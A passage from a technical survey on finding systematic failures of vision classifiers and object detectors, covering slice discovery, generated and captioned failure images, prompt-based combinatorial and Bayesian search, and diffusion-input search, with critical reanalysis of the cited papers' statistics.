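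CB-SLICE has two advantages in this comparison. It groups only misclassified images, and the planted slices make up a larger share of these than of the whole dataset. Its annotations also include the attributes behind some of the planted failures, such as the background in Waterbirds, so it only has to select the right attribute from a list rather than discover an unrecorded one. However, if the target classifier is not a concept bottleneck model, CB-SLICE requires training one, and that model's errors may differ from the target's.

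The groups can nevertheless reveal more than the planted attribute. The model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds on water, so the background alone did not explain its errors. In one group of misclassified land birds, the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds with that concept were water birds.

### Reports, metadata and single objects

Hospitals often have text to go with their images. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino's likelihood to embeddings that combine chest X-rays with doctors' reports and technical metadata. They planted a correlation between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung, made side views rare among X-rays of enlarged hearts, and flipped 30% of the positive labels for frontal views. The table shows precision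 at 10, averaged over 100 resampled training and test sets. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute.

| Embedding | Correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Report and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Metadata only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| Baseline | 47% | 30% | 67% |

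The 91% is not much of a discovery, because the metadata record the view. With wrong labels, only three of the seven embeddings that Liu and colleagues tried beat the baseline. They also report only the best of up to five groups in each run. The planted slice makes up 20% of each test set, so the best of five random groups of ten images would have a precision of about 35% on average.

In a single preliminary run, grouping only the misclassified images within each class more than doubled precision for nearly all the embeddings. CB-SLICE's lead over Domino may therefore come partly from using only errors.

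To explain a group of errors, Liu and colleagues look for words that are more common in its reports and metadata than in those of correctly classified images from the same class. For the group with wrong labels, the most distinctive word was "portable". A radiologist would know that portable machines take frontal X-rays, but another user might blame the machine for the errors.

Groups of whole images are too coarse for tasks such as object detection, because a detector can miss just one of several bicycles in a photograph. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with hypotheses instead of clusters. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle lying on the ground", partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then decides whether each object meets the condition, and the system turns the logits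 for "yes" and "no" into a score from 0 to 1.

GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if the error rate rises with this score. It sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, fits a line to the errors in each of many overlapping windows, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. This is a weak requirement if a window can contain as few as five objects. For example, if five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails only on the last two, the slope is 30. An alternative test, which should be harder to pass by chance, requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5.

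To evaluate the system, three computer vision researchers defined 42 slices from the errors of real models on about 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 73% for object detection, compared with 63% for the baseline. However, the benchmark replaces the models' predictions with the correct answers for all objects outside the 42 slices. In practice, a system would also have to handle isolated errors and slices the researchers had not thought of.

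### Failures that the dataset does not contain

None of these methods can find a failure that does not occur in the dataset. If one road sign in 100,000 is covered in snow, a random sample of 10,000 signs has a 90% chance of containing none. A larger sample from the same source may not help if the source has no photos taken in winter.

These methods may also miss a failure if the data contain only a few examples of it. If one sign in 1,000 is covered in snow, a sample of 10,000 signs will contain about ten snowy ones. A spotlight has to cover at least 2% of the data, or 200 signs, so those ten could make up at most 5% of its weight, even if the classifier got them all wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino can give a false sense of security when a model is failing on slices they do not recover. Looking for failures that are missing from the data requires collecting or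 generating new images.

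## Generating, captioning and retesting misclassified images

A text-to-image model can generate kinds of images that a test set lacks, such as road signs covered in snow, but the user has to know what to ask for. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, get their prompts from the classifier's own errors. They generate ordinary images of a class, let a captioning model describe the misclassified ones, and generate new images from the descriptions to see whether the classifier fails more often on them. Each caption is a hypothesis about when the classifier fails. (The results below come from the version of May 2023.)

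### When a caption counts

Let y be a class, z a caption and f the target classifier. The caption counts as a failure description if

$$P_{x\sim p(x\mid z,y)}\bigl[f(x)\neq y\bigr]\;>\;P_{x\sim p(x\mid y)}\bigl[f(x)\neq y\bigr]$$

The left side is the error rate on images of class y that fit the caption, and the right side is the error rate on images of class y in general. A second version counts only images misclassified as one particular wrong class, the target label. Nobody can sample from the true distributions, so Wiles and colleagues use Imagen to generate the images and Flamingo, a model that produces text about images, to write the captions. In practice, a caption meets the condition if the classifier misclassifies images generated from it more often than images generated from the class name alone.

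This condition is easy to meet because the general error rate is an average over everything an image of the class might show. Some captions must have an above-average error rate unless the classifier does equally well on all of them, so the size of the difference matters more than whether there is one. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) counts a sentence as describing a failure only if performance on the images it fits is below the dataset's average by more than a chosen amount.

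Csurka and colleagues also criticize earlier work for mostly judging failure descriptions by eye. They propose measuring the share of a method's sentences that pass the test and the share of images in a group that each sentence fits. Wiles and colleagues' retest covers the first measure, since it gives an error rate for every caption, but they do not measure the second.

### From an error to a short caption

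The search starts with a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The word in brackets comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Wiles and colleagues count an image as a failure only if the classifier's top three predictions include neither the correct class nor a close relative of it in WordNet. This excludes minor confusions, such as calling a crayfish a lobster.

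Next, they sort the failures by predicted class and group those with similar embeddings. This step is optional and saves computation. A bad grouping can lead to a useless caption and so hide a real failure, but it can't introduce a false one, because every caption still has to pass the retest.

Flamingo then describes the images. To show it the desired style, Wiles and colleagues give it three example photographs captioned with short sentences about the subject, its position and the background. They also make each caption begin with the original prompt, so that it always names the true class. For a group of images, they pool the sentences from all the captions and build a shared caption by repeatedly adding the sentence to which Flamingo assigns the highest probability across the whole group.

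Wiles and colleagues choose the most probable description of these images, though ideally they would choose the caption most likely to produce them. The two are the same only if all captions are equally common, which they acknowledge is false. Choosing the most probable description favours phrases that fit almost any photograph, such as "the background is blurred".

The retest generates new images from the caption and measures the classifier's error rate on them. If the error rate is high, Wiles and colleagues try each sentence of the caption alone with the original prompt, then drop adjectives from the best sentence. One caption of a misclassified fly mentioned a blurred green background, a fly in focus and a yellow flower, and the shortened failure description was "it is on a flower". Because the descriptions are in plain language, a user can edit them to test other explanations.

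### Flies on flowers and crayfish in nets

The main experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Wiles and colleagues picked three true classes at random but chose a wrong class for each by hand. For every prompt, they generated images until the classifier had assigned 20 of them to that wrong class.

| True class | Added to the prompt | All failures | Chosen wrong class | Rate of that error | Increase |
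|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% → 0.0032% | 14 times |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% | 497 times |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% | 3,721 times |

The last two increases are so large mainly because the errors were extremely rare to begin with. ResNet-50 mistook about one generated fly in 70,000 for a bee, and about one in 140 when the fly was on a flower. Failures of all kinds became nine times as common for flies and seven times as common for crayfish, which better indicates how much the captions matter to a user.

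Measuring such rare errors takes a lot of images. Wiles and colleagues generated 4.3 million images of plain crayfish to find 20 that the classifier labelled as chainlink fences, but only about 1,200 images of crayfish in nets to find the same number. The ratios are also imprecise, because each error rate is estimated from only 20 errors. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval runs from about 270 to 920 for the flies and from 2,000 to 6,900 for the crayfish.

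Since Wiles and colleagues chose the wrong classes by hand, these three pairs may not be typical. In a larger experiment with 36 other pairs, the misclassification rate rose by a factor of 2 to 2,264, with a median of about 13. The largest increase was for robins, which the classifier mistook for hummingbirds in 0.0032% of the plain images and 7.35% of those that showed a robin flying. It mistook jeeps for snowplows in 0.30% of the plain images and 17.86% of those that showed a jeep parked in snow.

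Some of these rates probably come from very few images. The published figures often match a count of exactly five errors, such as 17.86% (5 out of 28) and 41.67% (5 out of 12). The highest rate, 75% for classifying envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, could be 6 errors in 8 images.

Like the error rates of discovered groups, these results need a second measurement on new images. Wiles and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times for the flies and crayfish, generating up to 20,000 images for each prompt in each run. With the captions, flies were misclassified as bees at an average rate of 0.58%, and crayfish as chainlink fences at 2.09%. Without the captions, both rates averaged 0.00%. A Mann–Whitney test gave p-values of 0.00015 and 0.00006, so both failures are almost certainly real on Imagen's images.

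Better classifiers made the same error less often. Two Vision Transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/8, each mistook about 0.0002% of plain flies for bees. When the flies were shown with flowers, the rate was 0.023% for ViT-B/32 and 0.0027% for ViT-B/8. ResNet-50 made this error with flowers about 270 times as often as ViT-B/8.

### Other generators and real photographs

The failures might be peculiar to Imagen's images. ResNet-50 did much worse on real ImageNet test images than on generated ones. It misclassified 16% of the real Persian cats, 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish, but never as the chosen wrong class. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen produces more conventional pictures. The absolute rates in the table are therefore poor estimates of how often the classifier would fail in use.

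To check whether the fly and crayfish failures also occur on images from other sources, Wiles and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt with each of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and collected 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. They do not report a significance test for these small samples. The p-values in the table were calculated for this report from the published counts, using a two-sided Fisher's exact test.

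| Source of 30 images per prompt | Fly errors, plain → on a flower | p | Crayfish errors, plain → in a net | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 → 9 | 0.002 | 0 → 4 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | 1 → 2 | 1.0 | 4 → 16 | 0.002 |
| Google Image Search | 0 → 2 | 0.49 | 0 → 4 | 0.11 |

The counts for DALL-E 2 and Google include only images misclassified as "bee" or "chainlink fence". Wiles and colleagues describe the Stable Diffusion counts only as "failures", so these may include other wrong classes. Each failure appears clearly with one of the two other generators, which is good evidence that neither failure is specific to Imagen.

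The results on real photographs are consistent with the finding but do not establish it. The classifier made no errors on the first 30 photographs, so it would have had to make at least six on the second 30 for a p-value below 0.05. Pooling flies and crayfish gives six errors in 60 photographs against none in 60, and a p-value of about 0.03, but this doesn't confirm either failure separately. It is also unclear whether the flower misleads the classifier. Many flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which look like bees, so asking for a flower may change the insect as well.

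Wiles and colleagues also tested the captions from the 36 other pairs by downloading the first 100 search results for each prompt and running five ResNet-50s on them. For six pairs, the average error rate rose when the caption was used, most clearly for jeeps in snow (from 5.8% to 21.9%) and flying robins (from 1.1% to 10.3%). If we treat these averages as counts out of 100, Fisher's test gives p-values of about 0.002 and 0.01. The evidence from real photographs is stronger for these two failures than for those of the flies and crayfish, although these are the two clearest results out of 36.

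For the other 30 pairs, the classifiers never made the error in question, with or without the caption. Wiles and colleagues presume that 100 photographs were too few. That would explain why rare errors didn't appear, but six of these pairs had error rates above 12% on generated images. At a rate of 12%, the chance of no errors in 100 photographs is about three in a million. The search results may not have matched the captions, since few photographs online show an envelope with a red dot. If they did match, these failures are much rarer in real photographs than in images generated by Imagen.

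### Two datasets of generated failures

The same tools can produce large numbers of misclassified images. Wiles and colleagues started from ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 real photographs that are hard for ImageNet classifiers. Flamingo captioned each photograph in at most two sentences, and Imagen generated up to a thousand images per caption. The researchers kept images that a target classifier got wrong, up to a limit for each caption. This gave 12,332 failures of a ResNet-50 (the dataset IN-G-RN) and 9,536 failures of a Vision Transformer (IN-G-ViT).

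They tested many other networks to see whether the failures were specific to these two. They counted an error when the correct class was not among a network's top three predictions.

| Classifier | IN-G-RN | IN-G-ViT | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ResNet-50 | 100% | 79% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 from another random start | 78% | 77% | 10% |
| The original Vision Transformer | 59% | 100% | 6% |
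| Vision Transformer from another random start | 54% | 77% | 6% |
| Inception V3 | 69% | 74% | 14% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on a larger dataset | 39% | 50% | 5% |

Most of the failures therefore do not depend on the model's random initialization, and many also occur in quite different architectures. Larger models and models with more pretraining did better, but the best model still misclassified about a third of IN-G-RN. Any images in which Imagen generated the wrong object inflate these percentages.

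The generated images were somewhat closer to ImageNet, with Fréchet inception distances of 48 and 54, than the ImageNet-A images, with a distance of 57. All three distances are far above the 2.3 for ImageNet's own training images.

In a few cases, Wiles and colleagues searched the training data for the source of the error. The Vision Transformer had labelled a mushroom as a snail. The ten training images with the most similar features were all snails, with human skin and grass in the picture, while the ten most similar mushroom images had no such background. For a flagpole labelled "ski", the nearest training images showed skis against snow and blue sky. These matches make a spurious correlation plausible, but they do not prove that the skin or the snow caused the errors.

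Wiles and colleagues also retrained the Vision Transformer with 5% of each training batch taken from IN-G-ViT. Its accuracy on held-out images from that dataset rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.1%. They did not test whether it made fewer such errors on real photographs.

The network may have partly learned a rule that works only on Imagen's pictures. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 can tell apart the outputs of different text-to-image models with 100% accuracy, even after heavy blurring. A classifier that recognises generated images could learn to give less weight to the background only in those images.

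### Missed failures and misleading images

The pipeline can find failures but can't show that there are no others. It found that green backgrounds raised the failure rate for Persian cats to 0.64%, but missed that the rate was 8.15% for cats walking in the snow. The classifier mistook cats in the snow for snow leopards five times as often as it did cats on green backgrounds. The plain prompt rarely produces unusual scenes, so the pipeline rarely captions failures that occur in them. For example, ImageNet contains a picture of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which Imagen might almost never generate when asked for a lawnmower.

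Imagen also generates some things more often than they occur in nature. About one wild crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues counted nine blue ones among 100 generated crayfish. A classifier that failed only on blue crayfish would therefore have an error rate about 900 times higher on Imagen's crayfish than on wild ones. The search is also more likely to find failures on the kinds of images that Imagen generates too often.

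Captions can miss the detail that caused a misclassification. For example, the classifier labelled one image of a crayfish as a chainlink fence, and the caption described the crayfish's colour, its antennae and the direction it faced. According to Wiles and colleagues, the reason for the error is obvious to a person but hard to put into a short caption. New images generated from that caption would probably not reproduce the failure, in which case the pipeline would discard the hypothesis.

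To measure how often Imagen draws the wrong thing, they generated ten images for each of 200 classes. Of these images, 3.95% did not show the requested class, and 1.45% showed an object from the wrong WordNet family. The 1.45% figure is the relevant one for their definition of failure. It is higher than the failure rate they report for plain flies, so generator mistakes can matter a lot when the errors being studied are rare. Imagen was systematically wrong for only one class, the porcupine.

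These were simple prompts with unambiguous class names. More complicated captions can cause more mistakes. Given a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, Imagen produced an image with the lemon but no visible saltshaker. *FailureAtlas* (2025) finds detailed patterns of failure in common text-to-image models and gives preliminary evidence that these failures come from a lack of training data. If so, the generator may be least reliable on the rare scenes that a test set also lacks.

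### Newer generators and captioning models

People still need to check the descriptions that more recent captioning models write. *Beyond Benchmarks* used GPT-5 mini to describe clusters of real images. On photographs of dogs, the method could identify perturbations that the researchers had added, such as rain or blacked-out areas. On images of military vehicles, where the surroundings vary less, descriptions of different clusters overlapped. The paper concludes that the results do not yet justify full automation.

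A captioning model prompted to look for failures may report too many. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used such a model to explain errors in the vision systems of self-driving cars. On real images without those failures, the model correctly reported no failure for only 17% of cars and 23% of trucks. *Symbal* (2026) looks for systematic mismatches between images and their generated captions. Such mismatches would be especially harmful here because they could produce the same false hypothesis repeatedly.

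*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, the closest successor to the full pipeline. SAIA is an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It can run the target classifier, generate and edit images, and summarise what several images have in common. Once SAIA settles on a hypothesis, a second copy of the language model writes two sets of prompts, one with the suspected attribute and one without it, and the generator FLUX.1-dev turns them into images. If the classifier's scores on the two sets are too close, SAIA revises the hypothesis and tries again, up to ten times.

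SAIA's comparison isolates the attribute better than Wiles and colleagues' does, because their plain prompt doesn't specify the attribute, so some of the flies generated from it may also be on flowers. But SAIA looks for attributes that raise or lower a score, and a change in score need not cause an error. It found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A pedestrian on a pavement may get a lower score and still be detected.

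Using scores instead of errors also requires fewer images. In their evaluation, Li and colleagues generated ten images with the attribute and ten without. An error that occurs on 0.72% of images, as with the flies, would appear in a set of ten only about 7% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. When the dependencies were strong, a language model judge preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of three simpler methods 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The advantage was clearer when a classifier required two attributes at once. SAIA found both in four of five cases, while an agent without the revision step found both in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five cases, probably because it stopped after finding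 the first.

SAIA did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's priors bias it towards familiar explanations. They also warn that the results depend on the quality of the generated images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), which studies why modern text-to-image models fail as reliable sources of training data, suggests that newer generators will not necessarily fix this.

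Another way to deal with flawed images is to use them only to find real ones. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* instead presents AdaVision, which doesn't generate images at all. It searches LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, for photographs that match a description, and a user marks which ones the model gets wrong. GPT-3 then suggests further descriptions.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automates this for vision-language models that report objects an image does not contain. For each of 380 kinds of object, a language model writes 50 prompts for scenes that might mislead the vision-language model. One version of DASH uses these prompts to search ReLAION-5B, a later release of the same collection. The other first generates images in which the vision-language model reports the object but a separate object detector does not, and then searches for similar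 photographs. Both versions look for more photographs like each one that misleads the model, to check that the error is not isolated, and group the results.

Across three vision-language models, Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 groups containing 950,000 real images, far more than the 30 photographs per query in Wiles and colleagues' first check. For the model PaliGemma, searching with generated images found 3,895 groups, while searching with text prompts alone found 1,892. Some groups were hard to guess, such as images of beads that PaliGemma mistook for a leopard.

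However, the labels come from the object detector, so some of the photographs may contain the object after all. Augustin and colleagues set a strict threshold to make this less likely, which also discards some genuine errors. The groups contain only photographs on which the model failed, so their size does not show how often the model fails on such images.

Methods that measure error rates still need a lot of compute to generate enough images. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reduces the compute needed by using earlier results to choose which combination of attributes to test next.

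## Search strategies over prompts and diffusion inputs

Wiles and colleagues needed millions of images to find 20 rare errors with a plain prompt, but only about 1,200 with a suitable caption. When a failure is rare, searching for the right prompt is therefore more efficient than generating random images until the classifier fails. One can test a list of attributes systematically, use early results to decide which combinations to test next, or follow the classifier's gradient towards an image it gets wrong.

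| Strategy | What it searches | What it needs from the classifier | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial testing | A subset of attribute combinations, fixed in advance | Class probabilities | Failures that need more attributes at once than the test covers |
| Bayesian optimisation | The same kind of list, in an order that depends on earlier results | Predicted classes | Combinations that are hard for a different reason from those already tested |
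| Gradient search | The starting noise and text embeddings of a diffusion model | Gradients, which usually require the weights | Failures far from the starting image |

None of the three can find a failure on images that the generator is unable to produce.

### Combinatorial testing with PromptAttack

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, start from an operational design domain, which is a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system has to work. Their method, PromptAttack, requires an expert to describe these conditions as a few attributes, each with a list of values. It inserts one value of each attribute into a prompt template, which gives prompts such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". Stable Diffusion then generates 16 images from each prompt. The risk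 of a combination z is the target classifier's median loss on these images:

$$R(z)\approx\operatorname*{median}_{i}\bigl(1-f(y\mid x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $f(y\mid x_i)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The median protects against generator mistakes, because it hardly changes if three of the 16 images show no minivan. But it also hardly changes if the classifier gets seven images wrong and is confidently right about the other nine, so a combination with an error rate above 40% can look harmless.

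Five viewpoints, five types of car, eight colours and six kinds of weather combine into 5 × 5 × 8 × 6 = 1,200 prompts. Pairwise testing needs fewer, because it only requires every pair of values from two different attributes to occur together in at least one prompt. The colours and kinds of weather form 8 × 6 = 48 pairs, and each prompt contains only one of these, so pairwise testing needs at least 48 prompts. At 16 images per prompt, 48 prompts require 768 images, compared with 19,200 for all 1,200 prompts.

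Pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three attributes take particular values. The four attributes form 830 triples of values, and each prompt contains four triples, so 48 prompts cover at most 192 of them, or 23%. Covering them all would take at least 5 × 8 × 6 = 240 prompts. A prompt that exposes a failure also contains six pairs of values, so finding which pair matters requires further tests.

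Metzen and colleagues therefore covered triples of attribute values in their experiments on ImageNet classifiers. For minivans, the values of five attributes (viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background) can be combined in 18,720 ways, but 1,230 prompts were enough to include every triple.

### Planted errors and orange minivans

Prompts that specify a combination of attributes can produce rare images that a plain prompt almost never produces. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images of cars with a plain prompt and another 40,000 with prompts that each specified one of 100 combinations of colour, background and type. They used CLIP to estimate which combination each image showed. With the plain prompt, the rarest combination made up fewer than one image in 10,000, so collecting 16 examples would take more than 160,000 images. With the explicit prompts, every combination made up at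 least 0.5% of the images, where an even split would give 1%. The combination CLIP ranked highest matched the requested one for about 89% of the images. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to encode its prompts, so the two may share some mistakes.

The PromptAttack paper tests whether the method recovers known errors by planting them in a classifier built from CLIP. The classifier distinguishes cars from trucks by comparing an image's embedding with the embeddings of two short texts. To plant an error, the paper adds three more texts, for example about red cars, cars in a forest and SUVs. The closer an image is to all three, the more likely the classifier is to call it a truck. This takes no training, so it was easy to create 20 such classifiers.

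PromptAttack ranked the 100 combinations by risk, and a perfect ranking would put the planted one first. With at least 16 images per combination, the ranking was close to optimal. Five denoising steps worked well, so image quality mattered surprisingly little. Whether the images matched the prompt mattered more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than two newer versions, which let the car's colour leak into the background.

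This test was easy in some respects, because the planted errors used the same attributes and almost the same wording as the prompts, and PromptAttack tried all 100 combinations. The result shows that the risk estimate works when the combination with the planted error is among those tested, but not how often combinatorial testing would leave that combination out.

The clearest failure found in ImageNet classifiers involved images of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older convolutional network, labelled 25% of these images as snowplows. A Vision Transformer did so for 300 of 1,000 images, but it did not make this error when only one attribute differed from the neutral prompt. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and in snow, and that the rear view hides the lack of a plough, which would otherwise rule out a snowplow.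 In an analysis of variance, it took at least three attributes to explain most of the variation in the snowplow scores, so testing attributes in pairs could easily have missed this failure.

The researchers argue that the generated images really show minivans because ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, labelled only 1% of them as snowplows. But when they collected 16 matching photographs from the web, ConvNeXt-B labelled six as snowplows and VGG16 labelled eight. The failure therefore occurs on real images too, and for ConvNeXt-B it was far more common on these photographs than on the generated images. The real error rate remains uncertain because the researchers picked the photographs by hand after a CLIP search and had no comparison set of ordinary minivans.

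The prompt can also describe the failure poorly. One prompt that led to confusion with pickups specified people in the background, but many of the misclassified images showed none. For another prompt, which included the word "lightning", the generator produced good lighting instead. A user should therefore look at the images before concluding that people or lightning cause the error.

A second experiment searched for cases where two classifiers trained on the larger ImageNet-21k made the racist error of labelling people as apes. One classifier made this error on up to 25% of generated images of old African men with long hair. The other had its highest scores mostly for young Arab women. Metzen and colleagues compared only the outputs for "human" and "ape", ignoring all other classes, so these rates do not describe the classifiers' ordinary predictions. They also note that the images for the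 worst prompt looked alike, which suggests the failure affects a narrower group than the prompt describes.

Combinatorial testing lets Metzen and colleagues look for several wrong classes in a single run, because the choice of prompts doesn't depend on the results. They compared it with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the prompts with the highest risk, combines them and randomly changes some of their values. The evolutionary algorithm was slightly better at finding confusions with "pickup", the class it searched for, but worse at finding confusions with other classes, each of which would need a separate run.

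### Learning which combinations to test next

If the user only wants the combinations with the lowest accuracy, ignoring earlier results is inefficient. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues use the results so far to choose the next prompt. Their target classifier is a Vision Transformer that separates dogs from everything else with over 99% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. The prompts combine weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint. Removing impossible cases, such as a sunny night, leaves 1,032 combinations.

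Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate model, a cheap model that predicts the result of an expensive test. Here the expensive test is to generate 50 images and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. The surrogate receives a vector s with one entry for each attribute value, which is 1 if the prompt contains that value and 0 otherwise. From the n measured accuracies $a_i$, it learns a weight for each value by Lasso regression:

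$$\min_{b,w}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_i-b-w^{\top}s_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The last term sets the weights of unimportant values to zero, which helps when n is small. The predicted accuracy is $b+w^{\top}s$. Suppose b is 0.95 and the weights are −0.15 for a blue dog and −0.10 for night. The surrogate then predicts an accuracy of 0.70 for blue dogs at night, even if no test has combined the two.

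An acquisition rule chooses the next test. Le Coz and colleagues base theirs on expected improvement, which in its usual form is

$$\mathrm{EI}(s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(a^{*}-A(s),\,0)\bigr]$$

where $a^{*}$ is the lowest accuracy found so far and A(s) is the uncertain accuracy of a combination not yet tested. Let $a^{*}$ be 0.60. A combination that will certainly have an accuracy of 0.58 has an expected improvement of 0.02. One that is equally likely to have an accuracy of 0.40 or 0.90 has an expected improvement of 0.10, so it is the better choice although its average accuracy is higher. A standard Lasso gives only a single prediction, with no measure of uncertainty. If the rule uses that prediction alone, it picks the combination with the lowest predicted accuracy and loses the incentive to explore.

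To measure the savings, Le Coz and colleagues first tested all 1,032 combinations, which took about 200 hours on one GPU. They then ran each search strategy on the saved results. Bayesian optimisation found all 103 of the lowest-accuracy combinations after about 300 tests according to one passage of the paper, and after about 40% of all tests (413) according to another. At 12 minutes per test, that is 60 or 83 hours. A random search would have found about 30 of the 103 after 300 tests, and would need 1,023 tests on average to find them all. A genetic algorithm did much better than random search but not as well as Bayesian optimisation.

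They found combinatorial testing hardly better than random selection. This is expected because combinatorial testing is designed to cover the list, not to find low accuracies. In one comparison, all methods tested 61 combinations, the number the paper gives for covering every triple of values. But the seven locations, eight colours and three viewpoints alone form 168 triples, so 61 prompts cannot cover them all. The number is consistent with pairwise testing, which needs at least 56 prompts.

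The savings may be smaller in practice. With 50 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is almost six points, but the experiment did not account for this noise because it used the same saved results as both the measurements and the truth. A real user also wouldn't know when to stop. Le Coz and colleagues knew the search had found the 103 worst combinations only because they had already tested every combination.

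The linear surrogate would also have difficulty with a failure like the orange minivan, where the attributes were harmful only together, because it adds up the effects of single values. On the dog images, it ranked combinations about as well as a random forest, which can represent such interactions, so the effects of the attributes seem to have been mostly additive there. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss a combination that is difficult for different reasons from the others.

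The generator may also have caused some of the low accuracies. Almost all the images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons, which did not happen when snow replaced rain in the prompt. To remove bad images, Le Coz and colleagues kept an image only if CLIP matched it more closely to its own prompt than to any other. But every prompt mentions a dog, so this filter mainly checks the attributes and could accept an image without a recognisable dog.

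### Car poses that a prompt cannot control

Some attributes are hard to control with a text prompt. If the user asks Stable Diffusion for a car rotated by 50 degrees, the angle varies from image to image and is often wrong. This matters for object detectors, which have to recognise objects at any angle, size and position. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) use a separate model for each property they want to control.

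SCROD stands for "segment, control, rotate, outpaint, detect". It cuts a car out of a photograph, gives it a new colour while preserving its edges, and rotates it with a model that predicts how an object looks from another angle. It then shrinks the car, positions it and generates a background around it. Existing models tended to continue the car beyond its outline when filling in the background, so Boreiko and colleagues fine-tuned one on 19,721 street and object photographs. One full run takes about 50 seconds on a data-centre GPU.

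Failures can depend on small changes. The detector FCOS labelled a purple coupé at −80° as a suitcase with all 16 generated backgrounds, but labelled it correctly with all 16 when the angle was −70°. It labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 images, and enlarging the car corrected the error in 13. Each set of 16 images used the same generated picture of the car, so it is hard to know whether another purple coupé would have the same problem.

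In a larger test with plain backgrounds, Boreiko and colleagues also varied the randomness in the rotation step. A version of the detector Faster R-CNN failed on every image of a small sports car at −50° on a grey background, whatever the car's colour, and its most common wrong answer was "airplane". Another detector, RetinaNet, failed on only 4% of these images, which suggests that the car was still recognisable. However, Boreiko and colleagues chose this case from many because the detectors differed on it. The average error rate over all combinations ranged from 7% to 59% across five detectors. SCROD searches by brute force. It also handles only one object at a time, so it cannot yet test for failures when one car partly hides another.

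### Images on which two classifiers disagree

A list of attributes contains only what its author thought of. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) avoids the list by searching the inputs of Stable Diffusion directly. It uses a deterministic sampler, which always turns the same starting noise and text embeddings into the same image. The method can therefore compute how a small change to any of these inputs would affect a classifier's output, and improve the inputs step by step.

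To find differences between classifiers f and g, DiG-IN looks for an image x that f confidently assigns to class y and g does not:

$$\max_{z_T,\,C_{1:T},\,\varnothing_{1:T}}\;p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

Here $z_T$ is the starting noise, and $C_t$ is the text embedding at denoising step $t$. The vector $\varnothing_t$ starts as the embedding of an empty prompt, which the generator uses as a contrast to strengthen the effect of the text. Because each step has its own embeddings, the search can reach images that no single prompt describes. The search starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name.

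The diffusion model has learned to produce natural images, so the search is less likely to end in invisible pixel noise. Augustin and colleagues also average the objective over 16 randomly cropped and slightly noisy copies of the image, so a pattern that works only for one exact set of pixel values barely improves the average. The search takes 15 rounds of 25 denoising steps, so each result takes at least 15 times as much computation as generating an ordinary image, not counting the gradient computation.

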